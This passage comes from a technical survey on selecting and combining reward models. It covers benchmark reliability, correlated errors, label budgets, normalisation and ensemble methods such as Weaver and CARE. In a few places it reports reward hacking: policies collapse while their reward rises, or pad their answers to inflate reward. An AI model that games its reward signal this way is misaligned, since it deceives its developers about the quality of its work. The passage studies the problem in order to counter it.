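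How often all the models fail together also depends on the task's format. Chen found that when GPQA questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of the same questions, all of them failed on 10. With dozens of models and only a few options, one model will often be right by luck. Similarly, a reward model that guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of picking the better answer from a pair, but only a 1 in 100 chance of finding the one correct answer among 100. Benchmarks made of pairs may therefore understate how often an entire pool of reward models fails at best-of-n.

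Less overlap in errors helps when the models are equally good. In one of Chen's tests, a vote among three different models of similar accuracy beat a vote among three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. Errors correlated at 0.42 between the different models and at 0.80 between the single model's answers.

### Models trained together

Disagreement is easiest to interpret among reward models that share training data and an aim. Gleave and Irving (2022) explain in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data about equally well but may give different predictions on new inputs. For this reason, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, uses disagreement among models trained on the same data, though only as a rough measure of uncertainty. *Pessimism's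 Paradox* (2026) does the same with three reward models trained on different resamples of one dataset. Coste and colleagues saw the variance among their reward models grow during PPO, which fits this account.

Disagreement has been less useful for identifying individual mistakes. Gleave and Irving investigated why using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label had worked no better than choosing at random, even after 4,096 labels. They replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset, which let them calculate each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose modestly with more ensemble members and larger models, but was 0.36 at best.

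In a small experiment, Afrin and Shihab trained a policy on the prompts where reward models disagreed most. Compared with training on random prompts, this changed a held-out reward model's score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in three runs, which are too few to tell whether the method helps.

Even very similar reward models can disagree a lot. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten models on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs and compared their scores for the preferred answers in RewardBench. The variance across the ten models averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2-point gap between two answers means an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

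The ten models were ten scoring layers on one frozen language model, so the spread in their scores came from that last layer alone. Banerjee and colleagues checked that different zero points weren't the only cause, and found that the gap between the chosen and rejected answers also varied from model to model. Differences in scale could still account for some of the spread. The researchers also didn't compare familiar with unfamiliar prompts, so a variance of 4 may be normal for these models rather than a sign that a prompt is out of distribution.

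The disagreement was still useful as a reason for caution. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a version that penalised moving away from the original policy more heavily where the ten reward models disagreed. When a larger reward model scored the results, 29% of the ordinary PPO policies scored worse than the original, compared with 5% of the others. Average quality was about the same in both groups.

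The choice of starting model may matter more than the method for estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several such methods, including ensembles, on accuracy and on how well their confidence matched the results. Model size and the starting model made the most difference, and models already tuned to score answers were a better starting point than general pretrained ones.

### Models from a mixed pool

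When reward models are drawn from a leaderboard, much of their disagreement can be present even on familiar prompts. Models with different zero points or scales can differ on every score and still rank the answers identically. Subtracting each model's mean score for the prompt and then rescaling removes these differences.

Reward models may also disagree because they were trained for different aims. A model trained to prefer safe answers and one trained to prefer complete answers can score an answer about household chemicals differently, even if both were trained on thousands of similar examples. A developer could check whether the models disagree more on the new task than on ordinary prompts, but a rise might only mean that the new task brings these aims into conflict more often.

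Disagreement between reward models can be a misleading sign that a task is unfamiliar. Nguyen and colleagues' four reward models agreed less on open-ended requests from real users than on MMLU exam questions, although chat models have usually had far more training on such requests.

Labelled answers from the task itself are a better guide, and measuring the overlap doesn't take many. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of judges settled after about 200 labelled questions. Measuring rare failures of the whole pool takes more, because if all the models fail together on the same 1% of questions, a sample of 200 will contain only about two examples.

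## Can a leaderboard tell you which single model to pick?

A leaderboard is a fairly good guide to picking a reward model for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, it can rule out bad reward models but can't reliably rank the decent ones, because the result of training also depends on how well the reward model fits the policy.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 scores against both uses. For best-of-n, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with how well their selected answers did on the tests.

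Of the benchmark's six sections, factuality predicted these results best overall, and the mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, says in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that users who want to select or filter answers can pick the best model for their domain this way.

The correlation of 0.87 may be too optimistic for a developer choosing among a few strong candidates. The 113 reward models had a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

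The team used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train the same policy with 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained by DPO on similar preference data reached 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately trained badly | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
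| Same lineage, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference after PPO. The three models with the highest benchmark scores were the best at picking answers but worked poorly as rewards for PPO. The top one raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Without the three deliberately bad models, benchmark scores correlate at 0.66 with the best-of-16 results and at −0.72 with the PPO results. The second correlation is negative partly because the team chose to include mismatched models with high scores, but a developer who downloads the top model could easily end up with such a mismatch.

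Those three reward models of "different lineage" are still closely related to Tulu 3. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained base model with Tulu 3 and differs only in its later training. It is unclear why this difference matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, so a Llama-based reward model might push a Tulu policy towards Llama's habits instead of better answers.

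The two models in the third row are relevant to the out-of-distribution explanation because their preference data did not include the kind of prompts used in PPO. They had the same base model as most of those in the first row. One led to a score of 58.5. Three others with the same base model, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but trained on data that included such prompts, led to 59.5, 60.3 and 60.4. So unfamiliar prompts may have lowered the score by one or two points. But the datasets also differed in size and in how their makers collected the preferences, and the scores from two of the three comparison models differ by 0.8 points even though their listed settings are the same.

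The original RewardBench would not have been a better guide. The five mismatched models had the five highest scores on it, but all five produced worse policies than any of the nine well-matched models.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to reuse a top model's training data and settings, rather than the model itself, to train a new reward model from their own policy or a closely related model. In one of their examples, a combination of two preference datasets gave a Llama-based reward model a benchmark score of 72.9, but the policy trained with it reached only 54.5. The same data gave a Tulu-based reward model a lower benchmark score of 67.9, but its policy reached 60.4.

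### Human preference after training

In an earlier experiment, Frick and colleagues used human judges to check Preference Proxy Evaluations, their 2024 benchmark, which combines human preferences with the tests of correct against incorrect answers described earlier. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes the experiment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, nine reward models labelled them, and the team trained one policy by DPO on each set of labels. People then cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website that shows users answers from two anonymous models.

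| Reward model | Agreement with people on hard prompts | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (before this training) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
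| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of about 10 points either way. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, produced policies that did no better than the untrained one. Even so, by the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the best of these policies to the worst only about 56% of the time.

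The team compared several benchmark rankings, including RewardBench's, with the Arena scores. The two Skywork models show that a high rank can mislead. Malik and colleagues say Skywork's training data produces very high scores on existing benchmarks, of which RewardBench was the most widely used, yet neither model improved the policy. Choosing a reward model from the policy's own family wasn't a reliable rule either, since InternLM2-7B did better with this Llama policy than the Llama-based Skywork model did. DPO on a fixed set of answers may be less sensitive to model family than PPO, which scores new answers throughout training.

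Agreement with individual human choices was the best predictor of the Arena scores. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when the team rated each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of by its average. The team suggests that a policy can exploit any weak area during training, so a developer might do well to check a candidate's worst relevant category first. But the correlation comes from only nine reward models, which gives it a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and the team found this way of combining categories by trying several.

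### Why accuracy can miss what training needs

More recent studies of reinforcement learning also find that accuracy is a weak guide. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the policies instead.

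Their explanation starts from how reinforcement learning shifts probability between answers. In a simplified policy that treats answers as unrelated, the tendency to give an answer grows at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 but the policy gives it only 1% of the time. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the growth rates are 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy moves towards the mediocre answer about 18 times as fast and can get stuck there for a long time.

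Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average reward falls to −0.98, the best answer's probability grows at a rate of 0.020, and the mediocre answer's probability shrinks slightly. A benchmark could count the mediocre answer's low score as an error, even though that score helps the policy find the best answer. A reward model can also rank the answers perfectly and still train the policy slowly.

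Shang and colleagues used this to adjust the accuracy measure so that it ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better and reduced "regret", the share of the best reward model's improvement that a developer loses by choosing the most accurate one. The correlations were still below 0.4.

Two reward models can also get the same answers right for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Qwen3-14B was right on 87.9% of pairs from RewardBench 2 and RRM-32B on 88.5%. Training with Qwen3-14B steadily improved a policy, while training with RRM-32B made the policy's quality collapse even as the reward rose. Gemini 3 Pro checked the reasoning behind the correct choices and rejected 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's explanations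 and 36.7% of RRM-32B's. A typical bad explanation praised an answer's bullet points when its real merit was empathy. A policy can learn to produce bullet points without becoming more empathetic. However, the policy was Qwen3-8B, so the successful reward model also had the advantage of coming from the same family.

Larger reward models seem to work better when the training recipe stays the same. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a test of difficult chat requests. The policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its reward by giving longer answers. RewardBench scores tracked the quality of these reward models overall, but a higher score did not always mean a better policy.

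A later result is less favourable to benchmarks, even for best-of-n. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Of the three personalised benchmarks it compares, the best had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Judging by these values, the comparison seems to have used about six reward models, which is too few to say much about how well such benchmarks work.

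### Overall rank and subset rank

A developer usually cares about some sections of a benchmark more than others. The next table shows the best model in each section of RewardBench 2, next to the score of the overall leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The rankings cover the 21 models listed in the ICLR 2026 version of the RewardBench 2 paper (Malik et al.).

| Section | Best model | Its overall rank | Its score | Overall leader's score |
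|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 2 | 87.2 | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 89.8 | 77.6 |
| Safety | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 15 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Focus | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Ties | LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 3 | 90.6 | 81.2 |

The overall leader is a sensible choice for safety, where it is 0.2 points behind the top score, but not for mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, also has the lowest focus score of the 21 models. Rankings also go out of date quickly. The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) listed Gemini 2.5 Flash first when the benchmark launched in June 2025, but it was seventh by the conference version.

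An average score can rise while one ability gets much worse. *VERA* (2026) further trained language models that act as judges. After this training, a 14-billion-parameter judge's average on a slightly modified RewardBench 2 rose from 67.06 to 67.35, while its safety accuracy fell from 81.09% to 57.29%.

Section scores also help explain why the reward models trained only on Skywork data did worse at best-of-16 than their overall scores suggested. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base, the best Skywork-only model beat the best Tulu-only model overall, 66.7 to 63.5. Its lead came largely from focus, where it scored 93.7 against 71.3, and it was well behind on factuality, at 62.9 against 74.3. Factuality scores best predicted how good a model's picks would be, while focus scores were among the weaker predictors.

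In Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning experiment, Qwen1.5, the model that turned out best, beat Zephyr, the one ranked highest on the leaderboard, by only 75.13 to 74.87. This 0.26-point difference is too small to mean much, because with that number of test questions, each policy's average has a standard error of about three-quarters of a point.

On open-ended requests, Zephyr did best, followed by Eurus, Qwen and OLMo, judging by how the policy trained with each reward model fared against the routing policy. The chat section of RewardBench would have only partly predicted this order. Qwen scored nearly 40 points below both Eurus and OLMo there, which correctly placed it behind Eurus but wrongly placed it behind OLMo.

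### How much of a lead is luck

A benchmark contains only a sample of possible questions, so every score depends partly on which questions were drawn. If a model has a true accuracy of p, its measured accuracy on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 80% on 2,000 questions, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 1.8 points either way.

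RewardBench 2 scores are a little noisier than you'd expect from 1,865 prompts, because its six sections count equally and three of them have fewer than 200 prompts. The top model leads the second by 2.0 points, and its score has a standard error of about 1.1 points if we treat the ties score as an ordinary accuracy. The models ranked eighth to fifteenth are within 1.4 points of one another, so their order could easily change with a new set of prompts.

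Picking the model with the highest score also favors models that got lucky. If 100 models were equally good and had independent errors of 0.9 points, the top score would be about 2.2 points too high on average. The effect is smaller in practice because real models differ in quality and answer the same questions. It matters most when the leading models' scores are close, as they may be on Lambert and colleagues' original RewardBench, which Stanford's AIMS benchmark catalogue lists as saturated.

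Developers can also tune their models to a popular benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

Scores can change even when the model and the questions stay the same. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that accuracy varied when users of RewardBench's software changed the batch size, the number of answers that a model processes at once. On 985 preference pairs from another dataset, UltraFeedback, one strong reward model was right 76.4% of the time with a batch size of 1, 77.1% with 5 and 77.6% with 20. Small rounding differences can change which answer wins when two scores are nearly equal. A weaker model ranged from 42.9% to 48.0%, partly because of errors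 in how the software prepared the text. According to the article, an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most results of this kind.

A larger problem is that the benchmark and the task measure different things. Suppose benchmark scores and task results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. On average, the top model on the leaderboard then beats a random pick by r times as much as the best model in hindsight does. That is 87% of the possible gain at r = 0.87, the correlation for best-of-16, and 40% at r = 0.4. In Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning experiment, Zephyr gained 1.25 points over a random pick, or 83% of the possible 1.51. If the correlation is negative, as it was among Malik and colleagues' 14 decent reward models after PPO, a random pick would do better on average.

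### How many labels from your own task are enough

A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing the candidates on labelled pairs from the task itself, preferably written by the policy that the reward model will score. Suppose one reward model is right on 80% of such pairs and another on 75%. Only the pairs where exactly one model is right help to tell them apart. If d is the share of such pairs, the measured gap between the models has a standard error of

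√((d − 0.05²)/n)

If the models' errors are independent, d is 0.35. If their errors correlate at 0.5, about what Afrin and Shihab measured for public reward models, d falls to 0.18. Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging, but the two models become easier to compare because these errors affect both equally.

| Aim | Pairs needed, errors correlated at 0.5 | Pairs needed, independent errors |
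|---|---|---|
| Pick the better model 90% of the time | 115 | 230 |
| Pick the better model 95% of the time | 190 | 375 |
| An 80% chance of a statistically significant difference | 550 | 1,100 |

A developer who only has to choose a model needs far fewer labels than a researcher who wants to prove that two models differ. Choosing from a larger pool of models takes more labels. If the best of ten models is five points ahead of each of the others and the models' errors correlate at 0.5, about 365 labeled pairs are enough to identify the best one 90% of the time. Telling apart two models that differ by two points takes about six times as many pairs as telling apart two that differ by five, but choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by only two points.

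These numbers apply to answers like the labelled ones. In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers change, and a reward model that does well on early answers may fail on later ones, as RRM-32B did. To test for this, a developer could train the policy briefly with each of the two or three best candidates and have people compare the results.

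## Can the scores be combined so that a poor model does less harm?

Combining the scores can reduce the harm from a poor model if the developer knows something about which models are poor. Rules that treat every model alike can limit the effect of one outlier, but they can't correct the combined score when poor models outnumber a good one. Giving the good model more weight can, though most of the difficulty is finding the right weights without a large set of labelled answers.

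### Rules that need only the scores

In the earlier physics example, the good model scores answers A, B and C at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. One out-of-distribution model scores them at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and the other at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. Only A is correct, but B has the highest plain mean.

| Rule | A (correct) | B (wrong, polished) | C (wrong) | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
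| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.43 | B |
| Majority vote | 1 vote | 2 votes | 0 votes | B |
| Mean with weights 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.735 | 0.505 | 0.360 | A |

The first four rules would give the same results if the models swapped names, so they can't favour the good model. A heavier variance penalty makes things worse because the models disagree more about A than about B, which increases B's lead over A. Once λ passes 6, C wins because the models disagree about it least, but C is also wrong.

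The weights don't have to be precise. If the two poor models share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever the good model has more than 44% of the total, up from 33% in the plain mean.

The minimum also depends on each model's arbitrary zero point. Suppose one model scores every answer a point lower than before, so that its score is now always the lowest. The minimum is then always that model's score, which favors A if it is the good model and B if it is either of the others. The median has a similar problem, because when one of three models always scores lowest, the median is the lower of the other two scores. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt prevents this.

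### Putting the scores on one scale

Normalisation needs no labels, only a set of scores from each model. The usual methods fix different problems:

- Min-max scaling (lowest score to 0, highest to 1) fixes differences in zero point and range, but it is sensitive to outliers. If a model scores 99 answers between 0 and 1 and the last one at 20, the 99 end up in the bottom 5% of the scale.
- Percentile scaling (5th percentile to 0, 95th to 1) avoids this by cutting off anything beyond. But if a developer applies it to 100 answers to one prompt, the top five or so all score 1, and the model no longer helps to choose among them.
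- Z-scores subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so every model's scores have the same typical spread.
- Ranks ignore the size of the gaps altogether, so a near tie counts as much as a strong preference.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) warns that a mean and standard deviation computed in advance for z-scores may not hold when the data changes, as it does when a model is out of distribution. *DARC* (2026) instead computes them from the candidate answers to each prompt. This removes differences in zero point between prompts, but scaling within a prompt can also magnify trivial preferences, as shown earlier. In the physics example, min-max scaling within the prompt raises B's lead over A in the average score from 0.10 to 0.39. B also stays ahead with z-scores or ranks.

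Scores need to be normalised before they are added. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a policy trained on both a vote among its own answers and a measure of its certainty. When the researchers added the two signals first and then normalised the sum, accuracy fell, because certainty had roughly ten times as much influence on training as the vote. They avoided this by normalising each signal separately among the answers to the same prompt.

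None of these methods adds information that a model's scores lack. They may create ties, but otherwise they don't change how each model ranks the answers to a prompt, so a model that ranks physics answers at random still does so afterwards.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change the shape of the scale as well. They choose a reference score for each prompt and replace the reward r with

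u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the sigmoid is the probability that people prefer the answer to a reference answer. If beating the reference counts as "good", u is the log of the probability that the answer is good. u rises almost one for one with r when r is well below the reference score, but flattens out above it, so further gains in r add very little to u. The paper's default reference score is the 85th percentile of scores for the original policy's answers to that prompt.

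Adding the transformed scores of several models is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum measures how likely an answer is to be good on every property, provided the judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. After the transform, the first answer ranks higher because it has an 81% chance of being good on both properties, compared with 45% for the second.

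Wang and colleagues tested this with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best weighted sum of raw scores, and counted an answer as a success if it beat the original policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better in both best-of-n and PPO, as scored by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, the transform also reduced the policy's tendency to answer in lists, an error that persisted despite averaging in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The formula needs both of its parts, since subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing and using the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results worse.

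The transform helps when one model overrates a bad answer. In the earlier example with five models, the plain mean favored the bad answer. With a reference score of 2, the transformed scores average −0.47 for the good answer and −0.56 for the bad one, so the good answer ranks higher.

Multiplying the scores doesn't correct for a model that underrates a good answer. If the scores in the physics example are probabilities of being good, their product is 0.09 for A and 0.216 for B. The second out-of-distribution model's score of 0.2 for A works almost as a veto. That is desirable when each model measures something the developer requires, such as safety, but not when a model is wrong about physics.

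### Weights from known errors

If the models' errors are independent and average zero, the weighted mean has the smallest error when each model's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its error variance. For example, if the good model's errors have variance 1 and two weaker models' errors each have variance 4, the weights are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

When errors are correlated, the best weights also depend on the covariances. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives the general rule

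w ∝ Σ⁻¹1

where Σ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones. If the two weaker models' errors correlate at 0.5, the weights become 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, because the second weaker model adds less that is new. The table shows the error variance of each combination. The good model alone has 1.

| Weights | Independent errors | Weaker models correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
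| Equal | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Inverse variance | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Covariance | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement here comes from knowing that two of the models are worse. Knowing that their errors overlap adds little.

The covariance rule can also produce negative weights. If a weak model makes the same errors as the good model, but larger, subtracting some of its score cancels part of the good model's errors. This is risky when the variances and covariances are poorly estimated, so developers may prefer to allow only positive weights. A pool of 33 models has 33 error variances and 528 error covariances to estimate. Estimating them requires labels or another outside check on quality, and the weights can't correct a bias that the check misses.

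To measure how much good weights could achieve, Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted weights to all their scoring models using the correct labels for every answer in the test. This beat the plain average by 7.8 points on average and by up to 11.2. Keeping only the most accurate models and averaging them equally gained 3.6 points on average. Both gains are upper limits, because both methods used the test's labels. When the team fitted the weights on 1% of the labels instead, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average. This is unsurprising, since 1% of the labels covers only five to ten questions and there were 33 models to weight.

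A model's own confidence might replace some of the labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for simulated robots. Each model first encodes its input as a probability distribution, which stays close to a fixed reference if the model has learned little about that input. They therefore gave more weight to models whose distributions were further from the reference. In one walking task, this made training steadier than plain averaging. But most reward models on a leaderboard lack such an encoder, and the distribution for an unfamiliar input might also be far from the reference.

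### Weaver

Saad-Falcon and colleagues designed Weaver, the weighted method mentioned earlier, to find weights from very few labels. It has five steps:

1. Put the models' scores on one scale with percentile scaling.
2. Turn each score into a vote to pass or fail the answer, with a threshold set on a few labelled questions.
3. Drop models that pass nearly everything or almost nothing.
4. Estimate the accuracy of the remaining models from how often they agree with one another.
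5. Combine the votes on each answer into a probability that it is correct, and pick the answer with the highest probability.

The third step depends on the share of the policy's answers that are correct, which Weaver also gets from the labelled questions. If between 20% and 80% are correct, Weaver drops any model that passes fewer than 20% or more than 80% of answers. If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops only models that pass more than 80%. If more than 80% are correct, it drops only models that pass fewer than 20%.

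The fourth step is the clever one. Let π be the share of correct answers, aᵢ the probability that model i passes a correct answer, and bᵢ the probability that it passes a wrong one. Weaver assumes conditional independence: once we know whether an answer is correct, one model's vote tells us nothing more about another's. Then

P(i and j both pass) = π aᵢ aⱼ + (1 − π) bᵢ bⱼ

P(i passes) = π aᵢ + (1 − π) bᵢ

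Counting votes gives the left-hand sides of the equations, and the labelled questions give π. Weaver then searches for the values of a and b that best fit all the equations.

A simple case shows how models' agreement rates can reveal their accuracy without any labels. Suppose each model is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, with accuracy p. If two models agree at rate a, then 2a − 1 equals (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). If the good model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the good model agrees with each of them 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. The values of 2a − 1 are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For the good model, (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so p is 0.9.

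The last step uses Bayes' rule. It starts from the odds π/(1 − π) that an answer is correct. It then multiplies them by a/b for each model that passes the answer and by (1 − a)/(1 − b) for each model that fails it. A model that is right 90% of the time multiplies or divides the odds by 9, while one that is right 60% of the time multiplies or divides them by 1.5.

In the physics example, suppose the three models have these accuracies, half of all answers are correct, and a score above 0.5 is a pass. Only the good model passes A, so the odds that A is correct are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Only the other two pass B, so the odds that B is correct are 1 to 4, or 20%. Weaver picks A, while a majority vote picks B.

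### How well Weaver works

Choosing among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Weaver was right on 93.4% of MATH500 questions, 72.1% of GPQA Diamond, 94.9% of MMLU College and 90.2% of MMLU Pro. Its average of 87.7% is 4.2 points below the maximum possible with those answers and 15 points above the 72.7% for the leaderboard best.

However, much of that lead comes from the larger and better-suited pool. In another comparison in the paper, the plain average of the full collection scored 85.3% over the four tests, against 87.9% for Weaver, and was slightly ahead on MMLU College. Curves fitted to the results put the plain average at about 84%. The weighting method therefore seems to account for only about three or four of the 18.6 points between Weaver and the plain average of the top ten RewardBench models.

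In a version with smaller models, Weaver scored 70.0% on average, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer and 53.9% for averaging the top ten small reward models. In the fitted curves for this version, the plain average of all the small models levels off slightly above Weaver on MATH500 and MMLU Pro, but well below it on GPQA.

The team also tested individual steps with the larger models:

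| Version | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same threshold (0.5) for every model | 52.0% | 79.0% |
| Thresholds from 1% of labels | 67.1% | 84.5% |
| Thresholds from 5% of labels | 72.7% | 87.5% |
| No models dropped | 52.0% | 79.4% |
| Models that fail nearly everything dropped | 60.6% | 84.2% |
| Models that pass nearly everything dropped | 69.7% | 79.9% |
| Both kinds dropped | 72.7% | 85.2% |

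Dropping both kinds of model raised the average by 5.8 points, but nearly all the improvement came from GPQA, where the gain was 20.7 points. On MMLU Pro, dropping only the models that fail nearly everything gave 91.0%, while dropping both kinds gave 85.0%, so the rule can also discard useful models. How many labels Weaver needs is less clear. Using more than 5% brought no further gain, and in another table in the paper Weaver reaches 87.5% with only 1%.

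The labels in these tests also take unusually little work to produce. One answer key is enough to mark all 100 answers to an exam question, so ten labelled questions give 1,000 labelled answers. For open-ended writing, somebody would have to judge each answer separately.

Turning scores into votes throws away information. When all the labels were available, logistic regression on the original scores beat logistic regression on votes by 2.9 to 6.4 points. Votes are easier to work with when labels are scarce, because a developer doesn't have to learn what a score of 0.8 means for each model.

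Weaver needs a lot of compute because it runs every model on every answer. Its developers therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities, which cut the compute needed for scoring by more than 99%. On GPQA, the smaller model reached 71.8% after training on 80% of the questions, but only 42.6% after training on 5%, about the same as taking the policy's first answer. It is therefore useful only to a developer who has many questions from the task, though these don't need labels.

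### When Weaver's assumptions fail

Weaver has to assume that most of the models are better than chance. In the example above, accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce exactly the same agreement rates as 90%, 60% and 60%, so the equations alone can't determine which set is correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues made the assumption more likely to hold by excluding chance-level reward models beforehand, but that requires labelled questions, which a developer with a new task may not have.

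The assumption that the models' errors are independent is more worrying. Suppose the two weaker models are still right 60% of the time, but they agree 80% of the time instead of 52% because both favor polished answers. Their errors then correlate at 0.58, close to the 0.52 to 0.56 that Afrin and Shihab measured for public reward models. The same calculation now estimates the weaker models' accuracy at 89% and the good model's at 60%. In the physics example, the method would pick B and assign it a 98% chance of being correct. Even a correlation of 0.125 would make all three models look equally accurate, at 70%.

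A large, varied pool is safer than this pool of three because two similar models can't dominate the estimates, though a group of similar models that makes up most of the pool still can. Dropping models with extreme vote rates won't remove such a group if its members pass about half of the answers.

### Modelling the shared errors

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effect of true quality on the scores from that of hidden "confounders", such as length or style, that affect several models at once. Their experiments use 11 to 20 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompted as judges, rather than trained reward models.

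CARE has two versions. CARE-SVD inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits the result into a part for direct links between particular judges and a part for a few hidden factors that affect many of them. It assumes the strongest hidden factor is quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then looks at how the scores of all three groups vary together, which gives more information than looking at two groups at a time.

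On six datasets where judges give numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the lowest error every time, on average 17.37% lower than the plain average. The largest improvement over a majority vote was 26.8%. On six classification and preference datasets, one version or the other was the most accurate on five:

| Dataset | Plain average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
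| CivilComments | 69.0% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
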